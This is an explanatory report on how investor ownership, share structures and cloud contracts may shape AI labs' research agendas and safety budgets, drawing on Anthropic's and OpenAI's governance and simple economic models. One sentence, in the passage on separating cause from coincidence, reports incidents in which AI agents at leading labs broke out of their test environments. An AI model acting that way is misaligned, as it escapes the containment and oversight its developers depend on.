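# How investor ownership affects AI labs' research agendas and their safety research

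## Who owns the AI labs, and what research and safety work mean here

AI labs are organisations that research, design and train large artificial intelligence models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The work can cost far more than it earns. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on computing capacity alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Money from outside owners has covered such gaps.

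Those owners range from venture funds to listed technology companies, and they differ in what they want from a lab and how much say they have over it. Economists have studied for decades how a change of owner affects a company's research, mostly in industries such as electronics, software and pharmaceuticals. Whether their results hold for AI labs, and for AI safety work in particular, is a newer question with much less evidence.

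### Claims on money and claims on decisions

A share in a company usually carries both cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the profits, and on the proceeds if somebody buys the company. Control rights are the power to make or veto decisions through votes, board seats or contract terms. Founders and investors can divide these rights in almost any way they agree on.

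Suppose an investor holds 30% of the profits of a small lab and no votes. The founder holds 10% of the profits and all the votes, and the staff hold the remaining 60% of the profits. The investor would receive $30 million if the lab paid out $100 million, and $300 million if a buyer paid $1 billion for the lab. If the founder spends $20 million of the profit on studying whether the lab's models deceive their users, which will bring in no revenue, the investor receives $6 million less and the founder $2 million less, but only the founder has a say. The investor can complain, try to sell the stake or refuse to put in more money, but cannot stop the study or prevent the founder from closing the safety team.

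Real labs come close to this example. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a company sells shares to the American public, shows that its strategic business partners hold shares with a full claim on profits and almost no votes. One special share with no claim on profits gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Milder splits between profits and votes are common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

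### Kinds of owner

A venture fund raises money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, buys minority stakes in young companies, and typically has about ten years to return the money with a gain. Most of its return comes from a few companies that grow enormously, and it mostly collects that return by selling its shares to another company or on the stock market. Menlo Ventures, a Californian venture firm, put roughly $1 billion into Anthropic from 2023 onwards and held a stake worth about $14 billion by the time of the listing, according to press reports compiled in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

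Private equity firms usually buy whole, established companies. In a leveraged buyout, the firm pays largely with borrowed money, which the acquired company must repay, and aims to sell the company within several years. None of the labs in the table below has gone through a leveraged buyout. Private equity firms hold minority stakes in labs (Blackstone has one in Anthropic), but without the debt and full control that define a buyout. Venture funds, private equity firms, pension funds and hedge funds are all financial investors, meaning they hold a stake for its return.

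Strategic investors also want something for their own business. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and sell it cloud computing, so part of what they invest can come back as revenue. The technology commentator Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that such stakes are hedges against the failure of the investors' own AI work, and that the investors stop short of control only because control would raise red flags. This is his interpretation of their motives, and investors who simply expected a good return would hold much the same stakes.

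A lab's dependence on a supplier can look like an owner's influence. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reported that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of a competing lab, $1.25 billion a month for three years for computing capacity. Any influence this gives SpaceX comes from the supply contract and the scarcity of computing power, and would exist regardless of who owned Anthropic's shares.

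A parent company owns all or nearly all of a lab. It appoints the lab's head, sets the budget and can pay for research with money from its other businesses. SpaceX became such a parent when it absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in 2026. Capital spending in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion in 2025, and operating profits of $4.42 billion from its satellite internet service, Starlink, helped pay for it, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

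Public shareholders are the people and funds that buy a company's shares on a stock exchange. They can sell on any trading day, and most hold too little to influence the company alone. Founders often keep shares with extra votes so they can sell most of a company without losing control.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend its assets on its stated purpose, but its wealth can still depend heavily on a lab's value. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began that year with about $14 million on hand. If OpenAI lost value, so would nearly everything the Foundation has to give away.

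### Who owns which lab

The table gives the position in December 2026, with a date wherever the latest public figure is older.

| Lab | Who owns it | Who holds the deciding votes | On a stock market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of Alphabet's votes | Yes, through Alphabet |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director | No |
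| Anthropic | Amazon about 14.7%, Google about 13.7%, the rest with founders, staff, funds and the public | The seven co-founders on general matters; a trust elects most directors | Yes, since November 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk, with about 85% of SpaceX's votes | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, the parent of Facebook | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of Meta's votes | Yes, through Meta |
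| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, about 84% (2024) | Liang Wenfeng | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Its founders, venture funds such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, and Alphabet and Nvidia (2025) | Undisclosed | No |

The OpenAI stakes come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and predate a March 2026 funding round, in which the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Walter (2026), *OpenAI-Aktie*. If that valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the new investors bought about 14% of the company, and a 26% owner who bought no new shares would have fallen to about 22%. The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake, so the round did not change who controls OpenAI. The Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,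 cited safety concerns when he said the company would not go public in 2026.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* takes Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic from a filing the company made shortly before it set its final share price. Amazon has also invested through convertible notes, loans it can exchange for shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%. The trust has a majority on the board, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

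The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund firm, High-Flyer. The figure for his stake is two years old, and any outside money the lab has taken since would have reduced it. Safe Superintelligence is the venture-funded lab without products. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started it with two colleagues in 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe system more capable than any human.

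Founders hold the deciding votes at five of the six labs where control is publicly known, and a nonprofit holds them at the sixth. If outside financial investors shape research at these labs, they mostly do it in ways other than outvoting management. A decision that seems to come from investors may be the founder's own.

### What counts as research, and as safety research

A research agenda is the set of questions an organisation chooses to study and the money, staff and computing power it gives to each. The allocation matters as much as the list, because a lab can call a question a priority but assign few people to it. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic told prospective investors it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. How it divides them shapes its research agenda.

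Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, to detect when they do not, or to limit the harm they can do. Alignment research is the part of safety research that aims to keep systems acting as their makers intend. The definitions of capability and safety research depend on the purpose of the work, and a single piece of work can serve both purposes.

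Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that also improves a product. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly for safety reasons, to give a system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size that lacked this training. The method made the model better at following its users' wishes and a far better product. ChatGPT came out of that work later the same year.

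Because of this overlap, a lab's safety share depends on how it classifies its projects. The safety share is the fraction of a lab's research computing power, money or staff that goes to safety research. If a lab spends 5% of its research computing power on detecting deception in its models and 15% on learning from human feedback, its safety share is 5% or 20%, depending on whether it counts the second project as safety research. A lab that wants to look careful has a reason to choose the higher figure.

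### How studies measure research

Most studies of ownership and research rely on patents, because patents are public and dated, and list both an owner and an inventor. The simplest measure, a count of patents, gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. It also omits whatever a company keeps secret, which at an AI lab can include its most valuable training methods. New owners may also change how much of its research a company patents, so the count can rise even if the research stays the same.

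Economists estimate a patent's importance by counting the later patents that cite it. Older patents have had more time to be cited, so studies usually compare each patent with others from the same year and technical field. A patent with 12 citations scores 1.5 if the patents in its comparison group average 8. Citations show how useful an invention was to later inventors, which can be very different from its value to the public. A test that leads a lab to hold back a dangerous model might prevent great harm but never be cited, because nobody would patent it.

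Papers are a closer measure of what AI researchers produce, but owners can influence what a lab publishes. If a lab publishes half as many safety papers after a new investor arrives, it may have halved its safety research, or it may be doing the same research and publishing less of it.

Some studies instead track where researchers work. An inventor who appears on one company's patents in 2015 and on another's in 2018 has probably changed jobs. But anyone who leaves and never patents again drops out of the data, and people who leave soon after a stock market listing may do so more because of new wealth than because the research changed. Patents, papers and job moves also do not show how a lab divides its computing power, which is a large part of an AI lab's agenda.

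### How studies separate cause from coincidence

If companies produce less-cited patents after going public, the listing may have caused the decline. But founders may also tend to sell shares just after their best invention, when the price is high, in which case the decline would have happened anyway. Economists have three main ways to distinguish these explanations.

In a matched comparison, researchers pair each listed company with a private one of the same industry, age, size and patent record. This accounts for differences the researchers can see, but not for hidden ones, such as a founder's private knowledge that the company is running out of ideas.

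A difference-in-differences design compares changes instead of levels. Suppose listed companies fall from 10 citations per patent to 8, while similar private companies fall from 10 to 9.5 over the same years. The estimated effect of listing is (8 − 10) − (9.5 − 10) = −1.5 citations. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the groups and any trend that affected both. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the listing. Researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, which can support this assumption but cannot prove it.

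An instrumental variable is an outside event that pushes some companies towards a choice and has no other effect on the outcome. In a made-up example, every company in a study has applied to list on the stock market. Of those that apply just before the market falls, 60% list. Of those that apply in calm weeks, 80% do. Luck decided which group a company was in, so the groups should otherwise be alike. If the calm-week group later averages 9.0 citations per patent and the other group 9.4, the gap of −0.4 must come from the extra 20 companies in every 100 that listed. Dividing −0.4 by 0.2 gives an average effect of −2 citations per patent for those companies. The method fails if the market fall also hurt research directly, for instance by cutting off other sources of money. The result also describes only companies whose decision depended on the market, which may differ from those that would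 have listed anyway.

All of these designs need many companies, and preferably changes of owner that did not coincide with other upheavals, but AI labs offer neither. Anthropic went public within months of a series of incidents in which AI agents at several leading labs broke out of their test environments, and of public calls by the heads of those labs to slow development. If Anthropic's safety spending rises or falls in 2027, the new shareholders will be one possible cause among several. Its rivals make a poor comparison group because they went through the same period and compete with it for staff and customers.

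## How owners gain influence over a lab's research

Shareholders rarely vote on research. In an American company they elect directors, who appoint the chief executive, approve the budget and supervise the managers who decide which projects get staff and computing power. An owner who wants a lab to study different questions has to work through that chain or control something the lab depends on.

### Formal routes: votes, seats, vetoes and instalments

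An investor with most of the votes can replace directors until the board hires a chief executive who will run the research the investor prefers. An investor with fewer votes needs other shareholders to vote with it. Shareholders can also put proposals to the annual meeting, but in the United States most of these are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass.

A board seat gives an investor a vote on the budget and an early look at the lab's plans. Some investors accept an observer seat instead, which lets them attend meetings but not vote. Anthropic's board had seven seats shortly before the company went public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Outside investors elected one director through their preferred stock,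 the kind venture funds usually buy. An independent trust had the right to elect the other four, though one of those seats was empty.

Investors can also negotiate a veto over particular decisions, typically a sale of the company or an issue of new shares. These vetoes seldom cover research plans, but a veto over new shares can block the funding for one. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either 61% of the directors or the preferred shareholders' director to approve certain decisions, according to loops. A confidential agreement listed the decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether any concerned research.

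Finally, an investor can promise a sum and release it in instalments as the company meets agreed targets. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity. Those terms reward Anthropic for growing. An investor could also tie an instalment to a safety target.

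A parent company sets its lab's budget directly, so it doesn't need any of these methods. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more autonomy and did not get it.

### Informal routes: money, computing power and staff

A lab that spends more than it earns must go back to investors for money, and they can refuse. This gives investors influence over research even if they never make a threat. A chief executive who expects questions about revenue at the next funding round may move researchers to products months beforehand. The pressure is weaker on labs that can last longer without new money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes from the prospectus. A lab with such reserves can disappoint investors for much longer than a start-up with nine months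 of cash.

An investor gains a different kind of leverage when a lab depends on its cloud. Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer at Anthropic, according to Mint, so it has almost no formal influence. But Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's machines, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus that these partners could constrain or compete with it, and that it would suffer if they cut off or repriced its computing power, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*.

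The dependence is mutual to some degree. Amazon has built a data centre campus, Rainier, for Anthropic's models, and would struggle to find another customer of that size quickly. Press accounts of the prospectus describe no case in which a cloud partner used its position to change a research project. Most of the cloud partners' leverage comes from the scarcity of computing power rather than ownership, as is also true of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX.

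Employees can act in investors' interests because much of their own wealth is in the lab's shares. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by staff who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Because of the 20% limit, an employee who sold the full $2 million would have kept shares worth at least $8 million, and so would still have had a large personal stake in the company's next valuation.

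Founders have much larger stakes. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held roughly 240 million shares before the listing, according to the Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. If the share price falls by one dollar, each of them loses about $240 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so their personal share of that loss is about $48 million. The pledge weakens the financial motive considerably, although a founder who cares about the charities may still want a higher share price.

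### Fixed payments: Anthropic's cloud contracts

A lab that has committed to buying computing power for years ahead needs enough revenue to pay for it, whatever its owners want. Anthropic's commitments are commonly put at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it noncancelable. That figure comes from the Wall Street Journal's account of a draft prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes.

The $450 billion total can't be confirmed from the public prospectus because Anthropic redacted the aggregate, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Reuters worked from an earlier draft and calculated at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80% of it (some $414 billion) payable regardless of use or impossible to cancel. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never have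 to make. The firmest public figures are smaller. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it must pay Microsoft $44.9 billion, Google $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion. Anthropic owes these sums even if it leaves the capacity idle, but only as the cloud companies deliver it. The $450 billion also covers smaller suppliers, including up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented from Nscale and Lambda.

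Even the $276.2 billion is large relative to Anthropic's revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to almost $28 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise to stay.

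A simplified example shows how a fixed computing bill can affect research. Suppose a lab takes in $50 billion a year and spends $30 billion on computing power and $15 billion on everything else, including its researchers. If revenue falls to $40 billion and the lab can give up a fifth of its computing power, its costs fall to $39 billion and it stays in profit without dismissing anyone. If the computing bill is fixed, the lab loses $5 billion a year and must cut its other spending, raise money or find new products to sell. Safety staff who bring in no revenue would be an obvious place to cut.

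Paying for computing power in advance can also help safety research, because a lab that lacks customers for it can give the idle machines to safety researchers at almost no extra cost. Anthropic describes its computing power as one pool shared by all its work, and has been turning customers away for lack of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. While that shortage lasts, each hour of safety research on those machines means lost sales. In both cases the pressure comes from the contract, so a nonprofit that signed the same contract would face it too.

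### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab funded by donations. Its board could stop any project. Donors had no votes, and their only leverage was to stop giving, which mattered once the lab's leaders concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company beneath the nonprofit to take investors' money. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and, on paper, could still stop any research project, a power investors did not have. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Still, the need for computing power had led OpenAI to give investors a claim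 on the lab, which is one reason it is hard to separate the effects of that need from the effects of investor ownership.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, but neither a vote nor a board seat. Only OpenAI's board had the right to cancel a training run, but Microsoft could have made one very difficult by withholding more money or computing capacity, as far as its contracts allowed.

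On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors had voted to remove him. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Investors also pressed for his return. By 22 November, OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

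The board had the formal power to remove Altman but still lost within five days. Microsoft's offer gave the staff somewhere else to work, with computing power and rights to the technology they had built. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal endangered the sale. But many of them also admired him, and the directors gave them very little explanation. Investor pressure, personal wealth and loyalty all favored Altman's return, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much each contributed. The dispute was also about a chief executive, and the directors did not publicly ask for any research project to stop. A narrower decision, such as giving more computing power to the lab's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, might have met far less resistance.

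Investors then made funding conditional on a new structure. In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul its capped-profit company. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, disclosed in 2025 that it could cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete the change by the end of the year. In an open letter that April, critics including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene (Weiss, 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*). State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI could not safely go ahead over their objections. In May OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

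The conversion went through in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. Delaware's attorney general listed the conditions for not objecting:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
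- A safety committee of the Foundation can order protective measures, including a halt to the release of a model.
- Within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to governance.

Since then the safety committee has been able to stop a release, and the Foundation can replace directors who approve research it thinks dangerous. Microsoft and the other shareholders have neither power. But none of the conditions sets how much the company must spend on safety research, so a cut in that budget would go ahead unless the Foundation cared enough to confront the directors it appointed. The conditions also may not be permanent. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made it harder to list on the stock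 market at a good price.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its prospectus describes a share structure that divides financial and voting rights among five classes.

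| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and funds | Yes | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
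| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |

The founders' share decides general shareholder matters and the election of every director outside the Trust's group. Any four of the seven founders can direct how it votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. New share issues cannot dilute it. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

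The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the original design let the Trust elect one of five directors at first, and more as time passed or the company raised money. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves; they can only elect and remove the directors who might (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Anthropic explicitly denies them any authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

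The Trust's majority is also weaker than it looks. Of the seven directors, the Trust chooses three outright and other shareholders, in practice the founders, choose three. The seventh has the deciding vote if the two groups disagree. The Trust nominates this director but cannot appoint or remove them without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports.

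Observers have disagreed for years about who could overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently override or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, found that the Trust's share would last until the Trust chose to convert it. Both can be right, since any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in the Trust's own agreement, as loops reasoned in October 2026. That agreement was still secret, but Fortune had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

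On Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the founders and employees now jointly hold the power to override the Trust, and employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the listing shifted that power from outside investors towards people who work at Anthropic, and gave the most weight among staff to those who plan to give their shares away. The Trust did not gain any influence from the change.

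### Doubling the safety budget against shareholders' wishes

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to raise spending on safety research from $1 billion to $2 billion a year, and nearly all outside shareholders object.

Managers put the increase in the budget, which needs four of the board's seven votes to pass. The three directors the founders elect would probably support a plan the founders favour, so it would need one more vote, either from one of the Trust's three directors or from the seventh director. The trustees themselves do not vote on the budget.

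Angry shareholders could then try to replace the directors they help to elect. After the listing, each founder has about 1.6% of all votes through personal holdings, as the Financial Express reports, or 11% for the seven together. The special share raises their combined total to about 61%, so they would win even if every other Class A holder voted against them. Shareholders could defeat them only if no majority of the founders agreed. The special share would then follow the Class A vote, of which outsiders hold nearly four fifths, and the shareholders would win the seats that the founders normally fill, while the Trust's directors would keep theirs.

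A lawsuit would also be hard to win. Delaware lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its shares if that is less, sue over how directors balance its interests. Any large fund could meet that test at Anthropic. But the law protects a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. That protection easily covers an extra $1 billion for safety at a company that promises responsible development and earned $16.3 billion in half a year.

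Shareholders can still sell, which can push down the share price. A lower price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and makes stock compensation less attractive to staff, while its cloud bills stay the same. Over several years, this might persuade the founders to reverse the increase, even if shareholders never win a vote. The founders could also hold out, particularly while Anthropic has more than $100 billion in reserve.

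If the founders instead want to halve the safety budget and the trustees object, the Trust can replace its three directors with people who will vote against the cut. It still needs the vote of the seventh director, whom it cannot replace without the founders' consent. If that director sides with the founders, the cut passes four to three. Anthropic's structure therefore protects safety spending much better when the founders want it than when they oppose it.

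### Weiss's analysis of "aligned structuring"

Weiss calls arrangements that divide a start-up's votes and profits so that the public interest comes before profit "aligned structuring". He sets two conditions for encouraging or requiring them as public policy. They must change decisions about safety and ethics that would otherwise go wrong, and they must not deprive a lab of so much capital and talent that society loses more than it gains. He doubts that the designs of OpenAI and Anthropic meet either condition.

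Both labs gave powers to outsiders with no financial stake, whom Weiss calls alignment stewards. His most important objection is that investors, cloud partners and founders still control money, computing power and knowledge that the labs need. Even stewards who want exactly what the public wants may give way if their lab would otherwise collapse, since a failed lab can do no good. OpenAI's directors faced this kind of choice in November 2023.

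He adds that stewards may judge badly. A lab can release a dangerous model because its managers put profit first, which he calls a conflict problem, or because they failed to see the danger, which is a competence problem. Independent trustees help with conflicts, but they know less about the models than the people who build them. Lichtenberg's account of Anthropic's four serving trustees, who come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, partly supports this. Such people may be better at judging whether a process is sound than at noticing that a safety test measures the wrong thing.

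Weiss thinks profit caps do little when an investor mainly wants something other than dividends. A cloud company, for example, can earn money from a lab's computing bill or get early access to its technology, and a cap on dividends limits neither. He also argues that a cap makes investors more cautious with money, and so less willing to give up value now for the possible later rewards of stricter safety standards.

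Capping investors' returns can help or hurt safety, depending on which choice is the bigger gamble. For example, an investor whose return is capped at $2 billion might earn exactly that if the lab releases a model now, while a delay for safety work gives an even chance of $6 billion or $0.5 billion. The delay is worth $3.25 billion on average without the cap, so the investor would prefer it, but only $1.25 billion with the cap, so the investor would prefer the release. If the gamble is instead a reckless launch, with a one-in-ten chance of $30 billion and otherwise nothing, its average value falls from $3 billion without the cap to $0.2 billion with it, and the cap makes the investor prefer a certain $2 billion to the launch. At a lab racing for an enormous prize, the reckless choice may well be the bigger gamble.

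Weiss also thinks labs gain little from unusual legal forms. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can spend on safety if they can plausibly argue that it serves long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. If he is right, the spending decision in the example above would probably survive a lawsuit at an ordinary company too, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation matters less than its voting structure.

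Weiss's warning about cost fits the two labs least well. Anthropic raised $141 billion with its Trust already in place. But investors may accept almost any terms from a lab in such demand, and Weiss claims that most AI start-ups could not afford the same departures from normal practice.

### Whether the structures hold, and whom they protect

OpenAI's conversion is the best evidence that formal structures can withstand pressure from investors. Investors had tens of billions of dollars that depended on OpenAI becoming a simpler company, yet the nonprofit kept the right to appoint every director, partly because charity law gave two public officials a reason to intervene. Anthropic's arrangements are better protected against outside shareholders in one respect, because those shareholders cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy, while the founders' special share lasts.

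In November 2023, however, a board with full legal authority could not keep its decision in force for a week. The nonprofit also lost out in the conversion, because investors got rid of the cap on their returns. Both sides of the argument rely on a few events at one company. The evidence fits the modest conclusion that formal rights hold best when their holders have allies outside the lab and time to exercise those rights, and worst when the lab could lose its staff or computing power within days. Most decisions about a safety budget are slow, which favours the formal rights but also gives investors years to apply pressure that nobody has to disclose.

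Shielding a lab from its investors also gives more power to whoever remains, which at most of the leading labs means the founders. That helps safety research only if the founders want more of it than the shareholders do. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, some investors asked for more caution but could not outvote him. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

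## Why profit-seeking owners might fund too little safety research, or enough of it

Whether shareholders want less safety research than the public does depends largely on who benefits from it. Economists have given four main reasons why a profit-seeking company might neglect such work. They were writing about basic science, staff bonuses, share prices and innovation, and their arguments apply to AI labs to different degrees.

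### Benefits that go to other people

The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies do too little basic research because much of the benefit goes to others. A company pays for a project only if it expects its own gain to exceed the cost. A discovery about how materials behave may help dozens of industries, most of which will pay the discoverer nothing, so companies pass over some projects whose benefit to society would exceed their cost. Nelson expected companies with a wide range of products to do somewhat more basic research, since they are more likely to find a use for an unpredictable result.

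Appropriability is the share of a discovery's total value that the organisation paying for it can capture. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why this share is usually low. Suppose a company's tests show that a metal resists high heat. The company might charge people who use the metal for that reason, but it can hardly charge a rival who hears of the result and starts testing similar metals. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Knowledge is hard to sell directly because buyers cannot judge its value until they have learned it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

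Patents and secrecy let a company keep more of a discovery's value, but then fewer people use the discovery. Companies have since patented some basic research, and Nelson's *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* concedes that the original paper was not fully right on this point.

A lab that publishes a reliable test for deception in AI models gives it to rivals for free, and the test may protect many people who never buy anything from the lab. But rivals also benefit from published capability research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Labs' inability to capture the full value of their research (low appropriability) is therefore a reason to expect too little research of both kinds. It discourages safety research more than capability research only if labs capture a smaller share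 of safety research's value, which seems likely when the research prevents disasters that would mostly harm people with no ties to the lab.

### A model of the budget

A small model shows how much appropriability could matter. A lab divides 100 units of money between capability research, c, and safety research, s, to make this sum as large as possible:

2√c + 2φ√s

The first term is the lab's gain from capability research. Safety research is worth 2√s to everyone combined, and the lab captures a share φ (phi) of that value, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Because of the square roots, each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before.

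The lab does best when the last unit would bring in the same amount in either use. One more unit adds about 1/√c in capability research and φ/√s in safety research. Setting these equal gives s = φ²c, so the safety share is φ²/(1 + φ²).

| φ | Capability research | Safety research | Total value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 13.8 | 26.0 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 3.8 | 23.5 |

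A lab that captures a fifth of the value of safety research spends 3.8% of its budget on it, and the total value to everyone is 17% lower than if the lab split its budget evenly. If the owner also cares about the value it cannot capture, but only a quarter as much as about its own gain, φ becomes 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the safety share rises to 13.8%.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured φ for an AI lab, and the even split at φ = 1 comes from assuming that both kinds of research are equally valuable. The model also leaves out harm from capability research and projects that serve both purposes. It is most useful for showing how steeply safety's share of spending rises with φ. Doubling φ from 0.2 to 0.4 more than triples safety spending. If the lab also loses part of the value of its capability research, the split depends only on the ratio of the fraction of safety's value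 it captures to the fraction of capability's value it captures. A lab that captures a fifth of safety's value and half of capability's has a ratio of 0.4, and would again spend 13.8% on safety.

### Hard-to-measure work, share prices and early failure

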